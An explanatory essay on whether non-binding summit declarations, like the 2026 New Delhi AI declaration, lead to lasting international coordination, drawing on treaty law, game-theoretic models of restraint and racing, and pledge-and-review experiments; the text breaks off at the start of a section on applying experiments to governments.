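# Whether non-binding summit declarations produce durable international coordination

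## What a summit declaration is, and the claim that AI pledges were always weak

A summit declaration is a text that governments endorse together, in public, at the close of a high-level meeting. It usually sets out shared aims, and it usually creates no duty under international law. The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi ended this way in February 2026. There 86 countries, among them the United States and China, put their names to a joint declaration on artificial intelligence (AI). It held no concrete commitments to regulate the technology, as the news agency AFP reported in a story that Free Malaysia Today ran. (Counts vary a little, probably because some governments signed late. The list of endorsers under the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) has 87 countries, the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund, while CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*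 puts the total of countries and organisations above 90.)

The declaration covers seven themes, from job skills and energy use to "secure and trusted AI". Its participants mostly "take note of" or "recognize" initiatives, including a charter on wider access to AI, a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks called the Trusted AI Commons, and guiding principles for retraining workers. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a short text, and "non-binding" three times. The governments' strongest statement on danger is that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important.

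Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told AFP that the declaration was "another round of generic voluntary promises". She saw its long list of signatures as a mark against it. The United States had refused to sign the previous summit's statement, and she argued that its willingness to sign this one meant the industry must approve of the agenda. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, called the commitments "not completely inconsequential". He thought the most important thing was that there were any at all, and he wanted governments to build on them until they had binding law. Fortune (2026) quoted him expressing the same hope, apparently about a separate set of promises that companies made at the summit.

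Kak and Russell both take the text to be voluntary. They disagree about what such a text leads to, and there is plenty of evidence on that from outside AI, because governments have issued non-binding declarations on other problems for decades.

The New Delhi summit was the fourth in a series. At the first, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, governments including those of the United States, China and India agreed to work together on the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026). In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish their risk and safety protocols, according to Csernatoni's *The AI Governance Arms Race* (2024). The Paris summit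 of February 2025 gave more attention to economic opportunity, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed its statement. The New Delhi summit kept that emphasis, and the United States signed its declaration.

### Declarations, treaties and how to tell them apart

A treaty binds its parties under international law, whatever its title. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* sets four conditions for a treaty: the parties must intend to create legal rights and duties, they must be states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, international law must govern the agreement, and it must be in writing. A declaration, as diplomats ordinarily use the term, is not a treaty because its parties do not intend to create legal rights and duties. The Department of Justice Canada's *Definitions* adds that a declaration may still carry political or moral force,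 but that states do not ratify it. Ratification is the formal act by which a state consents to a treaty.

The title "declaration" does not reliably show whether a document is binding. Britain and China's 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong is a treaty. In the non-binding Rio Declaration of 1992, governments chose the word to signal that they were stating aspirations. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not intended to be binding, but its provisions may have reflected customary law (rules that states come to accept as binding through long practice) or become customary law later.

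So lawyers look for what the participants intended. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents the first conclusions on this from the drafting committee of the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that works on codifying international law. The committee defines a non-binding agreement as a written one between states or international organisations that "as such" creates no rights or obligations and has no other binding effect under international law. A clause disclaiming legal force is "normally sufficient" to show that an agreement is non-binding, but other provisions may contradict it. Committee members mentioned agreements that disclaim legal force and then lay down a procedure for settling disputes. If there is no disclaimer, the reader has to weigh the other evidence as a whole, including how the participants behaved afterwards.

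The New Delhi declaration is a decent test case. The governments labeled the charter, the Trusted AI Commons and the guidelines they hoped to advance "non-binding", but the declaration never states that it lacks legal force itself. There is still little doubt that it is non-binding, because a government that "takes note" of a voluntary framework has not committed to anything, and the text has no provisions on ratification or disputes.

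Arguments about how declarations grow into law often involve two kinds of treaty. A framework convention, roughly as InforMEA's entry *framework convention* describes it, sets aims and procedures and leaves specific duties to later agreements. A protocol, in this setting, is a further treaty made under the framework, usually with specific duties. The standard example is the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer of 1985 and its Montreal Protocol of 1987. Both are legally binding, but people sometimes overlook this and describe a vague first agreement followed by a strict second one as a declaration that "became" a treaty.

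### Legal force is only one property of a promise

People who call a pledge weak often mean several different things at once. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), the starting point for much later work on soft and hard law, separates three of them. Obligation means that a rule legally binds states. Precision means that the rule defines the required conduct without ambiguity. Delegation means that states have given a third party some authority over the rule. These dimensions vary independently, so high and low values of the three yield eight combinations, and treaties and declarations can each take more of them than their names suggest. The scheme leaves out depth, which matters just as much and is how far an agreement asks its parties to depart from what they would have done anyway.

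A non-binding pledge can be more precise than a binding treaty. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is binding, but Csernatoni finds its language on states' obligations vague enough to raise doubts about legal certainty. The non-binding Seoul commitments include a promise to publish a safety protocol, and an outsider can check whether a company has published one.

The 1985 ozone convention was legally binding but had little depth, meaning that a government could join and change very little. Its parties accepted duties, mostly to cooperate and share research, but none required them to cut a particular chemical by a particular amount.

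Oversight and legal force also do not always go together. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) is non-binding, but K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025) describes how UNESCO works with national bodies to carry out "readiness assessments" of individual countries. These are milder than inspections, since the state cooperates in the assessment and the subject is how prepared it is, but they still involve some outside scrutiny. Csernatoni criticizes the Council of Europe's binding treaty for lacking a robust mechanism for compliance reporting or enforcement.

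Legal force can still matter, but when a pledge fails, its lack of legal force is only one of several possible causes. A vague, undemanding pledge that nobody monitors might have failed just as badly if it had been a treaty.

### What it would mean for a declaration to work

Compliance is how closely a party's conduct matches its promise. Effectiveness is how much the agreement changed that conduct, compared with what would have happened without it. Either can occur without the other. A company that promises to publish a safety policy it has already written will comply in full, but the promise will have changed nothing. A government that promises to halve its emissions of a pollutant and cuts them by a third has not complied, but the promise may still have had a large effect if emissions would otherwise have risen. People tend to report compliance because it is much easier to observe.

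Coordination is durable if states keep acting together on a declared aim after the summit series ends or a leading government changes. Signatures are weak evidence of this. The United States signed at Bletchley, declined to sign in Paris after a change of president, and signed again in New Delhi. At Bletchley, governments agreed to manage the risks of frontier AI together. The New Delhi text is mainly about access, skills and growth, so signing it does not show that they are still managing those risks together.

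Over the years a declaration can go one of three ways:

- It lapses. Governments hardly ever repeal a declaration; they stop acting on it.
- It lasts without law. States go on meeting, reporting or changing their policies in line with the text, although nothing obliges them to.
- Its content becomes law, through a treaty or through domestic legislation. The usual name for this is hardening.

One declaration can do all of these at once, since it normally contains several promises and each can turn out differently. The outcomes are also provisional. Three years after the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was adopted, which is about the age of the Bletchley Declaration now, it had not yet led to a human rights covenant.

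### The claim in three parts

The common verdict on the AI summits is that their pledges were always too weak to last. It is really three claims, and a person can hold one without the others:

1. The AI pledges created no legal duty.
2. Lacking legal force, they were bound to lapse.
3. So little was lost when the summits turned from safety to opportunity in 2025.

Nearly everyone agrees that the pledges created no legal duty. Defenders of such texts do not claim that they are binding. In 2024, Csernatoni, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie Europe, described UNESCO's recommendation and similar initiatives as "good intentions without teeth". The French group CeSIA also said that the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lacked teeth. Several AI companies signed the call that November, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

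The International Law Commission's draft includes the words "as such" because a non-binding agreement can have legal consequences by other routes. Fife notes that it may bind a participant under that participant's own internal law, and that it may count as later practice when someone interprets an existing treaty. The Seoul commitments are further from international law than the government declarations are, because the committee deliberately excluded private entities from its definition. A company's promise is therefore not even a non-binding international agreement in this sense, and only domestic law or a contract could make it binding.

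The claim that the pledges were bound to lapse is a prediction, and people disagree about it. Csernatoni gives the best explanation of why they would. Without binding enforcement, she argues, companies can choose which guidelines to follow, and competition for technological superiority then lowers standards. But she doesn't claim that this is inevitable. She thinks voluntary commitments have a crucial role early in a technology's development, and she wants summits to lead to binding agreements, which would make no sense if every non-binding text were certain to fail. Her view in 2024 and Russell's in 2026 are closer than their tone suggests.

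K4DD, a British research programme on development and diplomacy, draws the opposite lesson from the same feature. Because breaking a non-binding text carries no built-in penalty, more states will join it, and they can adopt and revise it faster than a treaty. That seems right, but K4DD also ranks UNESCO's recommendation among the most "theoretically effective" instruments because it has been widely adopted. States would also widely adopt a text that required nothing of them, which is Kak's point about New Delhi, so the number of signatures can't show whether the recommendation is effective.

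Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, dispute the prediction on different grounds. They defend the current mix of forums, codes and standards bodies against proposals for one central authority, such as the calls by UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's Sam Altman for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. They argue that if one forum in a network fails, others carry on. Their examples include the AI safety institutes that grew out of the Bletchley meeting and the bodies that run the internet's addresses and standards with little government involvement. If they are right, asking whether the Bletchley text itself survived is too narrow, because its work may continue elsewhere. The internet comparison is weaker than it first looks, as they partly concede, because AI raises far broader questions of public policy than technical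 compatibility does, and deep cooperation between the United States and China is unlikely.

Natorski (2025) takes a less comforting view in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Many companies and civil society groups take part in the forums, but states still decide the agenda, the text and how it is implemented. On this account, a non-binding commitment lasts as long as the governments behind it want it to. It won't necessarily lapse, but its survival depends heavily on who is in office.

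The claim that little was lost in 2025 is more often implied than argued, and it does not follow from the other two. Even if the pledges had no legal force and would have faded by 2030, they might have changed what companies did in the meantime, in which case ending them earlier was a loss. If Russell is right that voluntary texts are material for later law, the change of subject in Paris may also have prevented a treaty that nobody had yet begun to draft, which is a hard loss to see. Conversely, even pledges that last for decades are no loss when they end if the signatories would have behaved the same way without them.

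The critics are not consistent on this point. Four months before the Paris summit, Csernatoni warned that its turn toward economic growth could sideline critical questions of AI safety. That worry is reasonable only for someone who thinks the earlier summits had achieved something or were about to.

Some governments would be content to see safety declarations fade, whether or not the pledges in them were weak. "We totally reject global governance of AI," said Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, in New Delhi, the day before the release of a declaration that the United States signed. The United States had explained its refusal to sign in Paris by warning that regulation could hold back innovation, and in a separate declaration with India it promised an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". A government with this position has no reason to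 hope that safety declarations last, and proof that they do would be a reason to sign fewer of them. By contrast, Swissinfo's *Dozens of countries call for ‘safe, reliable and robust AI’* reports that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, urged other countries to organise themselves and create global governance, so that AI does not become the monopoly or duopoly of the United States and China. Switzerland hosts the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

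## Theory: when promises without legal force can change what states do

States usually have reasons other than legal compulsion for keeping their promises, even in treaties. This weakens the prediction that the AI pledges were bound to lapse, which draws on the idea that states keep promises because the law makes them. Courts can rarely hear a dispute between states unless both consent, and no police force carries out the judgment. A government that keeps a treaty usually does so because it wants the other parties to keep their side, because it cares about its reputation, or because it would have behaved the same way anyway. These reasons can also apply to a declaration, though perhaps more weakly.

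### Why governments choose texts that do not bind them

Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, called informal agreements the most common form of international cooperation and the least studied. He used the term broadly, for anything from an oral deal to a detailed executive agreement. In his account, a treaty makes a promise more credible because the state stakes its reputation on it. It stakes less on an informal agreement, and governments choose informal agreements for that reason. They can reach them quickly and quietly, without the political obstacles of ratification, and change or drop them later. Informal agreements can also settle major issues, as one did in ending the Cuban missile crisis.

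All of these advantages except secrecy help to explain summit declarations, which governments publish and hope people will notice. In the United States, for example, the Senate must consent before the president can ratify what American law calls a treaty, but a summit declaration needs no such vote.

The legal scholar Andrew Guzman found it puzzling that states often choose non-binding agreements, or leave out monitoring and dispute settlement. States have few ways to enforce promises against each other, so one would expect them to make each promise as credible as they can. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, summarise his explanation: a state may be unsure whether it can keep its word, and so prefers a form in which breaking it does less damage to its reputation.

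Shaffer and Pollack also describe how the legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal treat binding and non-binding texts as suited to different situations. States tend to use binding law where cooperation brings large benefits and cheating would be tempting and do serious harm. They turn to softer texts where agreement is hard to reach, because there are many parties, the facts are uncertain, the issue is politically charged, ratification is difficult or the gains fall unevenly. Both sets of conditions can hold at once. An agreement on a dangerous new technology, for example, might be both hard to reach and tempting to break. If states then settle for a soft text, that does not show that a soft text is enough.

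Defenders of soft law add that it can be more ambitious, since governments will promise more when they do not fear enforcement. The legal scholar Kal Raustiala, whom Shaffer and Pollack cite, prefers to separate an agreement's form from its substance. The distinction is useful here because negotiators can give up legal form to get more demanding content, or accept weaker content to get a treaty. An observer who looks only at the form will miss this trade-off.

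In all these explanations, governments choose the form that suits the problem. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, explains the choice through politics instead. States may choose informality because domestic politics would block a formal body, or because their negotiators want to keep their freedom of action. When states disagree about how formal to be, power helps decide whose preference wins. On this view, a non-binding text might simply be the most that a powerful participant would accept.

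None of this is settled. Koremenos (2011) knew of no systematic test of Lipson's insights twenty years after he published them.

### States keep promises, and they also choose which ones to make

The optimistic case comes from work on treaties. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that no one can measure how well states comply in general. For example, a statistician would have no clear way to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They propose, as a working assumption, that states tend to comply, for three kinds of reason. First, officials have limited time and cannot weigh the pros and cons afresh every day, so they follow the established rule by default. Second, negotiation makes each government work out what it wants, and sometimes change its mind, so the final text usually fits the signatories'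 interests fairly well. Third, states feel obliged to obey treaties they have ratified.

When a state falls short of a promise, Chayes and Chayes think deliberate cheating is seldom the cause. The wording may be ambiguous, the state may lack the means to do what it promised, or the change may take a long time. After the Soviet Union broke up, its successor states inherited a duty to destroy nuclear weapons, and many of them might not have had the money or expertise to do it. A government that agrees to cut sulfur dioxide emissions by 30 percent has to change the behaviour of power companies and drivers, which requires legislation and inspectors and takes years.

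The sense of legal obligation does not carry over to declarations. Bureaucratic routine does, but only if the text contains something officials can do regularly, such as publishing test results, rather than a sentiment such as recognising the importance of security. Ambiguity also has a different effect in a vague declaration, where it mostly makes breaches impossible rather than causing them.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) answered this school of thought by arguing that states choose treaties much as school orchestras choose pieces, so a good compliance record may only show that states avoid promises they would find hard to keep. In their example, a school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the music. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district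 that made no cuts, and finds about the same low number in both. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces.

Correcting for this selection effect requires knowing how deep the promise was. Downs and colleagues judge that SALT II, an arms control treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, had little depth. It required real cuts in launchers and bombers but let each side's total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. Their main example of deeper cooperation is trade. As governments agreed to lower trade barriers further, they also made violations much easier to punish, and Downs and colleagues do not believe that governments would have accepted the lower barriers without the easier punishment.

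Chayes and Chayes note that the parties to the whaling convention complied fully with its quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high. They still considered compliance a fair first approximation of effectiveness. That approximation is less reliable for declarations, which are even easier to join than treaties.

Downs and colleagues concede that some deep agreements survive with little enforcement, such as the treaties that cut nuclear and conventional forces at the end of the Cold War, although the Soviet collapse makes it hard to tell how much difference those treaties made. Downs and colleagues also concede that there is little case for enforcement if states seldom gain by cheating on a partner who cooperates.

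### When a promise alone is enough

An example shows how much depends on that second concession. Two states, A and B, are developing a dangerous technology, and each can either restrain itself or race. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each state, with A's payoff first. Only their relative sizes matter.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
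| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In an assurance game, each state does best if both show restraint and worst if it restrains alone. Suppose a state gets 4 if both restrain, 3 if it races while the other restrains, 2 if both race, and 0 if it restrains alone. If state A believes that B will restrain with probability p, A can expect 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Restraint is the better choice once p exceeds 2/3. A declaration can therefore lead both states to restrain, without a court or a penalty, if it raises each one's confidence in the other past that threshold, say from 1/2 to 3/4.

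But the declaration has to be credible. Even a state that plans to race wants its rival to believe its promise of restraint, because its payoff from racing is 3 if the rival holds back and 2 if the rival races too. A promise alone is therefore weak evidence that a state will hold back. It is more convincing if the government has already done something that would make no sense for a state planning to race, such as closing a programme or opening its laboratories to visitors.

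Now change one number, so that racing alone pays 5 instead of 3. Racing gives A an average of 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, and this exceeds 4p for every possible p. Even if A is certain that B will restrain, racing is better by one point. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round no declaration solves it, however sincere everyone was at the signing. (Real people do not always play as the theory predicts, as laboratory experiments show.)

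States usually meet more than once, which can give them a reason to keep their promises. Suppose both states show restraint until one breaks the promise, and both race forever after that. Let w be the weight a state puts on the next round relative to the present one, reflecting both its patience and the chance that there will be a next round. Keeping the promise forever brings 4 in every round, for a total value of 4/(1 − w). Breaking it brings 5 now and 2 in every later round, for a total value of 5 + 2w/(1 − w). Keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it when w is at least (5 − 4)/(5 − 2), or 1/3.

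That condition is easy to meet, but it assumes that the other side sees the breach at once. If the breach stays hidden for k rounds, the cheater collects 5 in each of them before cooperation ends, and w raised to the power k must be at least 1/3. For k = 3, w must be about 0.69, and for k = 10 about 0.90. Suppose that a round is a year, that a government discounts next year by 5 percent, and that it sees a 30 percent chance that the arrangement will end anyway, perhaps after an election abroad. Its w is then 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. It will keep the promise if a breach would be found within a year, but break it if detection would take three years. Verification helps by making detection faster.

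Declarations regain some of their usefulness in repeated play, because repetition makes mutual restraint possible but two states that expect each other to race will still race. Suppose w is 1/2, detection is immediate, and each state chooses between racing for ever and restraining until the other cheats. A state should then restrain if it believes there is at least a 2/3 chance that the other has also chosen restraint, which is the same threshold as in the assurance game. A declaration can help states reach that level of confidence, but they also need verification to make restraint worthwhile.

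Deeper promises are harder to sustain. If racing alone pays 10, the weight has to be 3/4 even when detection is immediate. Downs and colleagues found the same pattern in a more detailed model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent survives if each country can respond to a breach with two periods of high tariffs. The deepest cut the countries can sustain is 37.19 percent, which requires the threat of endless punishment.

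Such threats are hard to believe because carrying them out hurts the country that does so. In the example, the victim of a breach also drops from 4 to 2 in every later round, so it has good reason to forgive. The problem is worse with many parties, because a state that retaliates by polluting or arming more also harms the partners that kept their word.

Detecting violations does little good if nobody acts on them. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding properly to those it knew about or suspected. Regulation of oil tankers eventually worked better. From 1954 to 1978, governments had little success in limiting how much oil ships discharged at sea. They then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive. Inspectors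 could see whether a ship had the tanks, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the required certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Advocates of transparency and advocates of punishment both cite this case as support, and compliance seems to have depended on both.

### How a non-binding text can become law

A declaration that cannot hold states to a demanding promise may still lead to an agreement that can. According to Shaffer and Pollack's summary, Abbott and Snidal describe three paths to stronger cooperation. A framework convention can gain more precise duties over time, an agreement among a few states can gain members, and a non-binding instrument can lead to binding commitments. States can also combine these paths. A declaration can start states along them in at least four ways.

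A declaration can serve as a negotiating mandate, in which governments order talks on a treaty, ideally with a forum and a date. This commits them to almost nothing of substance, but ministries then have to agree on positions and defend them abroad. Chayes and Chayes think governments sometimes discover new interests in this process. They defend loose first agreements on similar grounds, as a possible start to "increasingly serious and concerted attention to the problem". However, a mandate does not guarantee that its sponsors will accept the resulting treaty. The United States sponsored negotiations on the law of the sea, which ran for more than ten years, and then rejected the result under a new administration.

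Shared expertise can make agreement easier before formal talks begin. The United Nations Environment Programme held a first meeting on the ozone layer in 1977, eight years before the Vienna Convention, and an international panel worked on climate change for two years before formal talks began in 1991. Besides informing the drafters, such work can change what governments expect to gain. If scientists persuade both governments in the example that racing alone is more dangerous than they had thought, the payoff from racing alone may fall from 5 to 3, and a promise that was hopeless becomes workable. Although Downs and colleagues stress enforcement, they accept that ideas, technology, prices and domestic political change have together done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. They add that nobody knows much about how to produce such changes on purpose.

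Governments can also write declared principles into domestic law without waiting for a treaty. The legal scholar Janet Levit, whose work Shaffer and Pollack discuss, describes informal rules that begin in fairly small groups and "bubble up" until official legal systems adopt them. Domestic law can make the principles more durable, because a new leader can ignore a predecessor's declaration immediately but has to repeal a statute, and by then regulators, courts and companies may have adjusted to it. But each country writes its own version, and countries that do nothing are not breaking a promise.

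Finally, a few willing states can form a club and let others join later. Downs and colleagues suggest limiting membership to states that will not need to break the rules often, so that the members can set a higher standard and enforce it. They offer this as one reason many deep agreements have few members and large ones tend to be shallow. Outsiders will join only if they gain from membership or lose by staying out, and the ozone treaty used trade penalties against non-members. A club also has to include the states whose restraint matters, because ten countries may achieve little by holding back if an eleventh is racing ahead.

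### When a softer text competes with a stronger one

These routes suit governments that broadly want the same thing but lack time, knowledge or trust. Shaffer and Pollack think scholars have too readily assumed that governments share aims in this way. In their view, states often promote a new text because they dislike an existing one and hope to weaken it. A government that cannot repeal a treaty may be able to get a friendlier forum to adopt a declaration that conflicts with it, and then cite the declaration whenever someone invokes the treaty.

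They trace the blind spot partly to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone agrees on what cooperation means and the only worry is cheating. Richard McAdams, a legal scholar they cite, searched a database of legal writing and found more than 3,000 articles that mentioned the prisoner's dilemma but only 75 that mentioned the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both players want to cooperate but on different terms. The example above also leaves out disagreement over terms. Suppose there are two ways to restrain, one worth 5 to A and 3 to B, the other worth 3 to A and 5 to B. Both are better than racing, which is worth 2 to each. The states now argue about which version to adopt, and the loser has a reason to reopen the question elsewhere. Verification doesn't settle the argument or remove that reason.

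Shaffer and Pollack expect soft and hard law to support each other where powerful states agree, and to work against each other where those states disagree and several overlapping institutions deal with the same subject. Their main example is the long dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. They argue that in such conflicts governments bargain harder over an informal declaration because they fear that someone will use it against them elsewhere, so it loses the openness that made it attractive. The treaty also becomes less certain, because there is now a rival statement of what the rule should be. Shaffer and Pollack (2011) found a similar pattern in security, where states and others used non-binding statements about humanitarian intervention to undermine long-standing rules on the use of force.

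The argument does not imply that every non-binding text is meant to undermine existing rules. Shaffer and Pollack expect states to prefer binding instruments even when challenging those rules, if they are sure of their interests and can win enough support, and to use non-binding ones otherwise. They also think such conflict can be useful, because it can make decision makers in one field take account of another.

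Their list of tactics includes using one soft text to counter another, which may be the tactic most relevant to the AI summits. The Bletchley Declaration's subject slipped down the agenda without anyone repealing the declaration, since later summits could adopt texts about growth and access. This is consistent with either deliberate displacement or a simple change of priorities. Telling them apart would require knowing whether the governments that pushed for the new agenda wanted the old one to fade. The American delegation's open rejection of global governance in New Delhi is some evidence that at least one of them did.

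## Experiments and surveys: whether people and governments keep pledges

In the two-state game, a promise changed nothing if racing was each state's better choice regardless of what its rival did. That result assumes that players care only about their own payoff. Economists have tested this assumption by having people, usually students, play similar games for real money, with and without a chance to make promises first. Many of these experiments use a version of the public-goods game. Each player decides how much to keep and how much to put into a common fund, which benefits everyone equally, including players who put in nothing.

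### Cheap chips, expensive chips and a catastrophe

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, designed a game to resemble the Paris Agreement, under which countries set their own emissions pledges and review each other's progress. Each of the five players in a group received 5 black chips worth €0.10 each, which stood for cheap ways of cutting emissions, and 15 red chips worth €1 each, which stood for expensive ones such as removing carbon dioxide from the air. The instructions never mentioned climate, so the players did not know what the chips stood for. Every chip a player contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group.

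If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, a catastrophe cost every player €20. Above 50, the risk fell steadily, reaching zero if the group contributed everything. Since a group had only 25 black chips, it could not reduce the risk without contributing some red ones. Each player held €19 in a separate fund, so nobody could end up owing money.

Once the group has passed 50 chips, another red chip lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, which is worth €0.40 to each player on average. With the €0.05 added, each player gains €0.45. The five players together gain €2.25 from a chip that cost its owner €1. The group therefore does best if everyone contributes everything, but each player does better individually by keeping the red chips. Each player ends with €24 if everyone contributes everything, compared with €14.50 if nobody contributes anything.

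### Why it matters whether anyone knows where the danger starts

Much of this temptation comes from uncertainty about the threshold. Suppose the players knew that 75 chips would keep them safe, and each planned to contribute 15, including all the black ones. Each would finish with €27.75. A player who secretly contributed nothing would save €10.50 but set off the catastrophe and finish with €17.50, so no one would gain by cheating. However, contributing nothing is still the best reply if the others contribute nothing too, so this is the assurance game again, and a pledge can help.

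An earlier experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), compared known and unknown thresholds for catastrophe. When players knew where the threshold lay, avoiding catastrophe was a coordination problem, which groups usually solved. Uncertainty about how much damage the catastrophe would do made little difference, but uncertainty about the threshold's location turned the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation collapsed. This is discouraging for climate policy, and perhaps for AI, where nobody knows what level of capability would be seriously dangerous.

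In other experiments, players work towards the threshold over several rounds. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes one with 240 participants in groups of six. Each player starts with $40 and contributes $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. When the threshold is known, the group must contribute $120 in total, or everyone loses 90 percent of their remaining money. If all six contribute $2 in every round, each keeps $20. A player who contributes nothing keeps $40 if the others still reach $120 and $4 if they don't. Before the first and sixth rounds, players propose a total for the group and pledge an amount of their own, but neither is binding.

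Even with a known threshold, such a group has to agree on who pays. In 2011, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues studied this in a similar game in which some groups had richer and poorer members. Inequality made it harder to reach the threshold. Letting players make pledges helped, especially when richer players showed early that they would contribute more.

### Talking, announcing and agreeing

Sally (1995) and Balliet (2010) each pooled the results of many earlier experiments on social dilemmas, and both found that players cooperate considerably more when they can communicate. This conflicts with the standard theory of the single-round prisoner's dilemma, which predicts that players will defect even if they can talk first. Balliet found a larger effect for face-to-face discussion than for written messages.

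Communication seems to help partly by encouraging cooperative people to persist. In the game reported in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, communication improved results even in culturally mixed groups. It did not change the behavior of genuine free riders, who kept benefiting without paying. But cooperative players became more tolerant of a growing shortfall and did not give up as failure approached. A declaration that works this way might hold a coalition together through a bad year, even if it persuaded no free riders to contribute.

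Promises also work better when players can compare them with actual contributions. *The Value of Non-Binding Announcements in Public Goods Experiments* reports classroom experiments in which players could announce their contributions in advance and had a reason to exaggerate. The announcements helped most when everyone saw each player's promise and actual contribution after every round. This fits the theory's emphasis on detection, although players here reacted to the information without any formal penalty.

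How well an agreement works also depends on how much it demands. Dannenberg (2016), in *Non-binding agreements in public goods experiments*, compared agreements that required full cooperation from everyone with agreements that set only a minimum contribution. When players could not punish each other, the modest agreements worked better because players were more likely to form and keep them. Groups initially formed the ambitious agreements, but some members then broke them. Barrett and Dannenberg cite this work as evidence that a non-binding arrangement can undermine cooperation by giving players another source of frustration.

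Downs and colleagues warned that a good compliance record may only show that states chose easy promises. Dannenberg's result confirms that people keep easier promises more often, but it also suggests that easy promises can be worthwhile, since a modest agreement that players keep can do more good than a demanding one that they break.

A veto may strengthen a pledge. Lippert and Tremewan (2021) had pairs of players use a pledge-and-review procedure in which either player could veto producing the public good. The procedure made the pairs more efficient in every setting tested, which theory had not predicted. This result is hard to apply to summits, because a government that dislikes its partners' pledges can withhold its own effort but usually cannot stop everyone else's.

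### Review raises promises more than contributions

The 2016 experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg is the most direct test of pledge and review. Players first proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal became the target. Each player then pledged a number of chips. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. Finally, players contributed in two stages, and after the first they saw what everyone had given.

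The players were 195 students in Magdeburg, split into 39 groups, and each group played under one of four conditions. One condition had no review. In the other three, players graded each other on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). The grading took place after the pledges in one condition, between the two contribution stages in another, and at the end in the third. The grades did not affect payoffs.

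In all four conditions, the average pledge fell short of the target and the average contribution fell short of the pledge. Review clearly raised targets when it came after the pledges or at the end, and it raised pledges at least slightly regardless of timing. Its effect on contributions was much weaker. The largest difference was among players who knew they would be graded at the end. They contributed 19 percent more than players without review, which lowered the average risk of catastrophe from 84 to 62 percent. That improvement would be valuable if real, but with only about ten groups per condition, chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in nine.

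Barrett and Dannenberg found no direct effect of review on contributions, but they did find an indirect one. Players who expected a review proposed higher targets, which led to higher pledges, and higher pledges led players to expect more from the others. For every additional chip that players expected the others to contribute on average, they contributed about three-quarters of a chip more themselves.

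So a pledge seems to matter mostly through what it makes other people believe, as the assurance game would suggest. That also makes it fragile. Barrett and Dannenberg sorted the groups by how many chips they contributed in total:

| Total contributed | Groups | Average target | Average sum of pledges | Free riders per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 chips or more | 11 | 93.6 | 91.4 | 0.09 |
| More than 50, fewer than 75 | 22 | 91.4 | 84.6 | 0.41 |
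| 50 chips or fewer | 6 | 85.3 | 74.5 | 1.66 |

A free rider here is a player who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The groups that failed completely had still pledged about 75 chips, enough for an even chance of avoiding catastrophe. They differed much more in the number of free riders, and once cooperative players saw someone holding back, they cut their own contributions in the second stage. (The table does not prove that high pledges cause success, since generous people probably both pledge more and give more.)

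Before anyone had contributed, players gave better grades to those who pledged more. At the midpoint, they graded only on contributions. At the end, among players who had contributed the same amount, those who had pledged more got worse grades, because many players with high pledges had not kept them. In the final review, players gave themselves an average grade of 2.4, while their peers gave them 3.6 (lower is better). This is a reason to distrust any review in which governments assess only themselves.

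The experiment gives some support to both sides of the argument about non-binding pledges. Players contributed between 46 and 60 percent of the money in their chips, depending on the condition, whereas purely self-interested players would have contributed nothing. But 28 of the 39 groups failed to reach 75 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that governments should combine review with other measures, such as trade arrangements or agreements on particular gases.

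### From students to governments

Nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the Paris Agreement, but an experimenter can run the game again without the review and compare the results.

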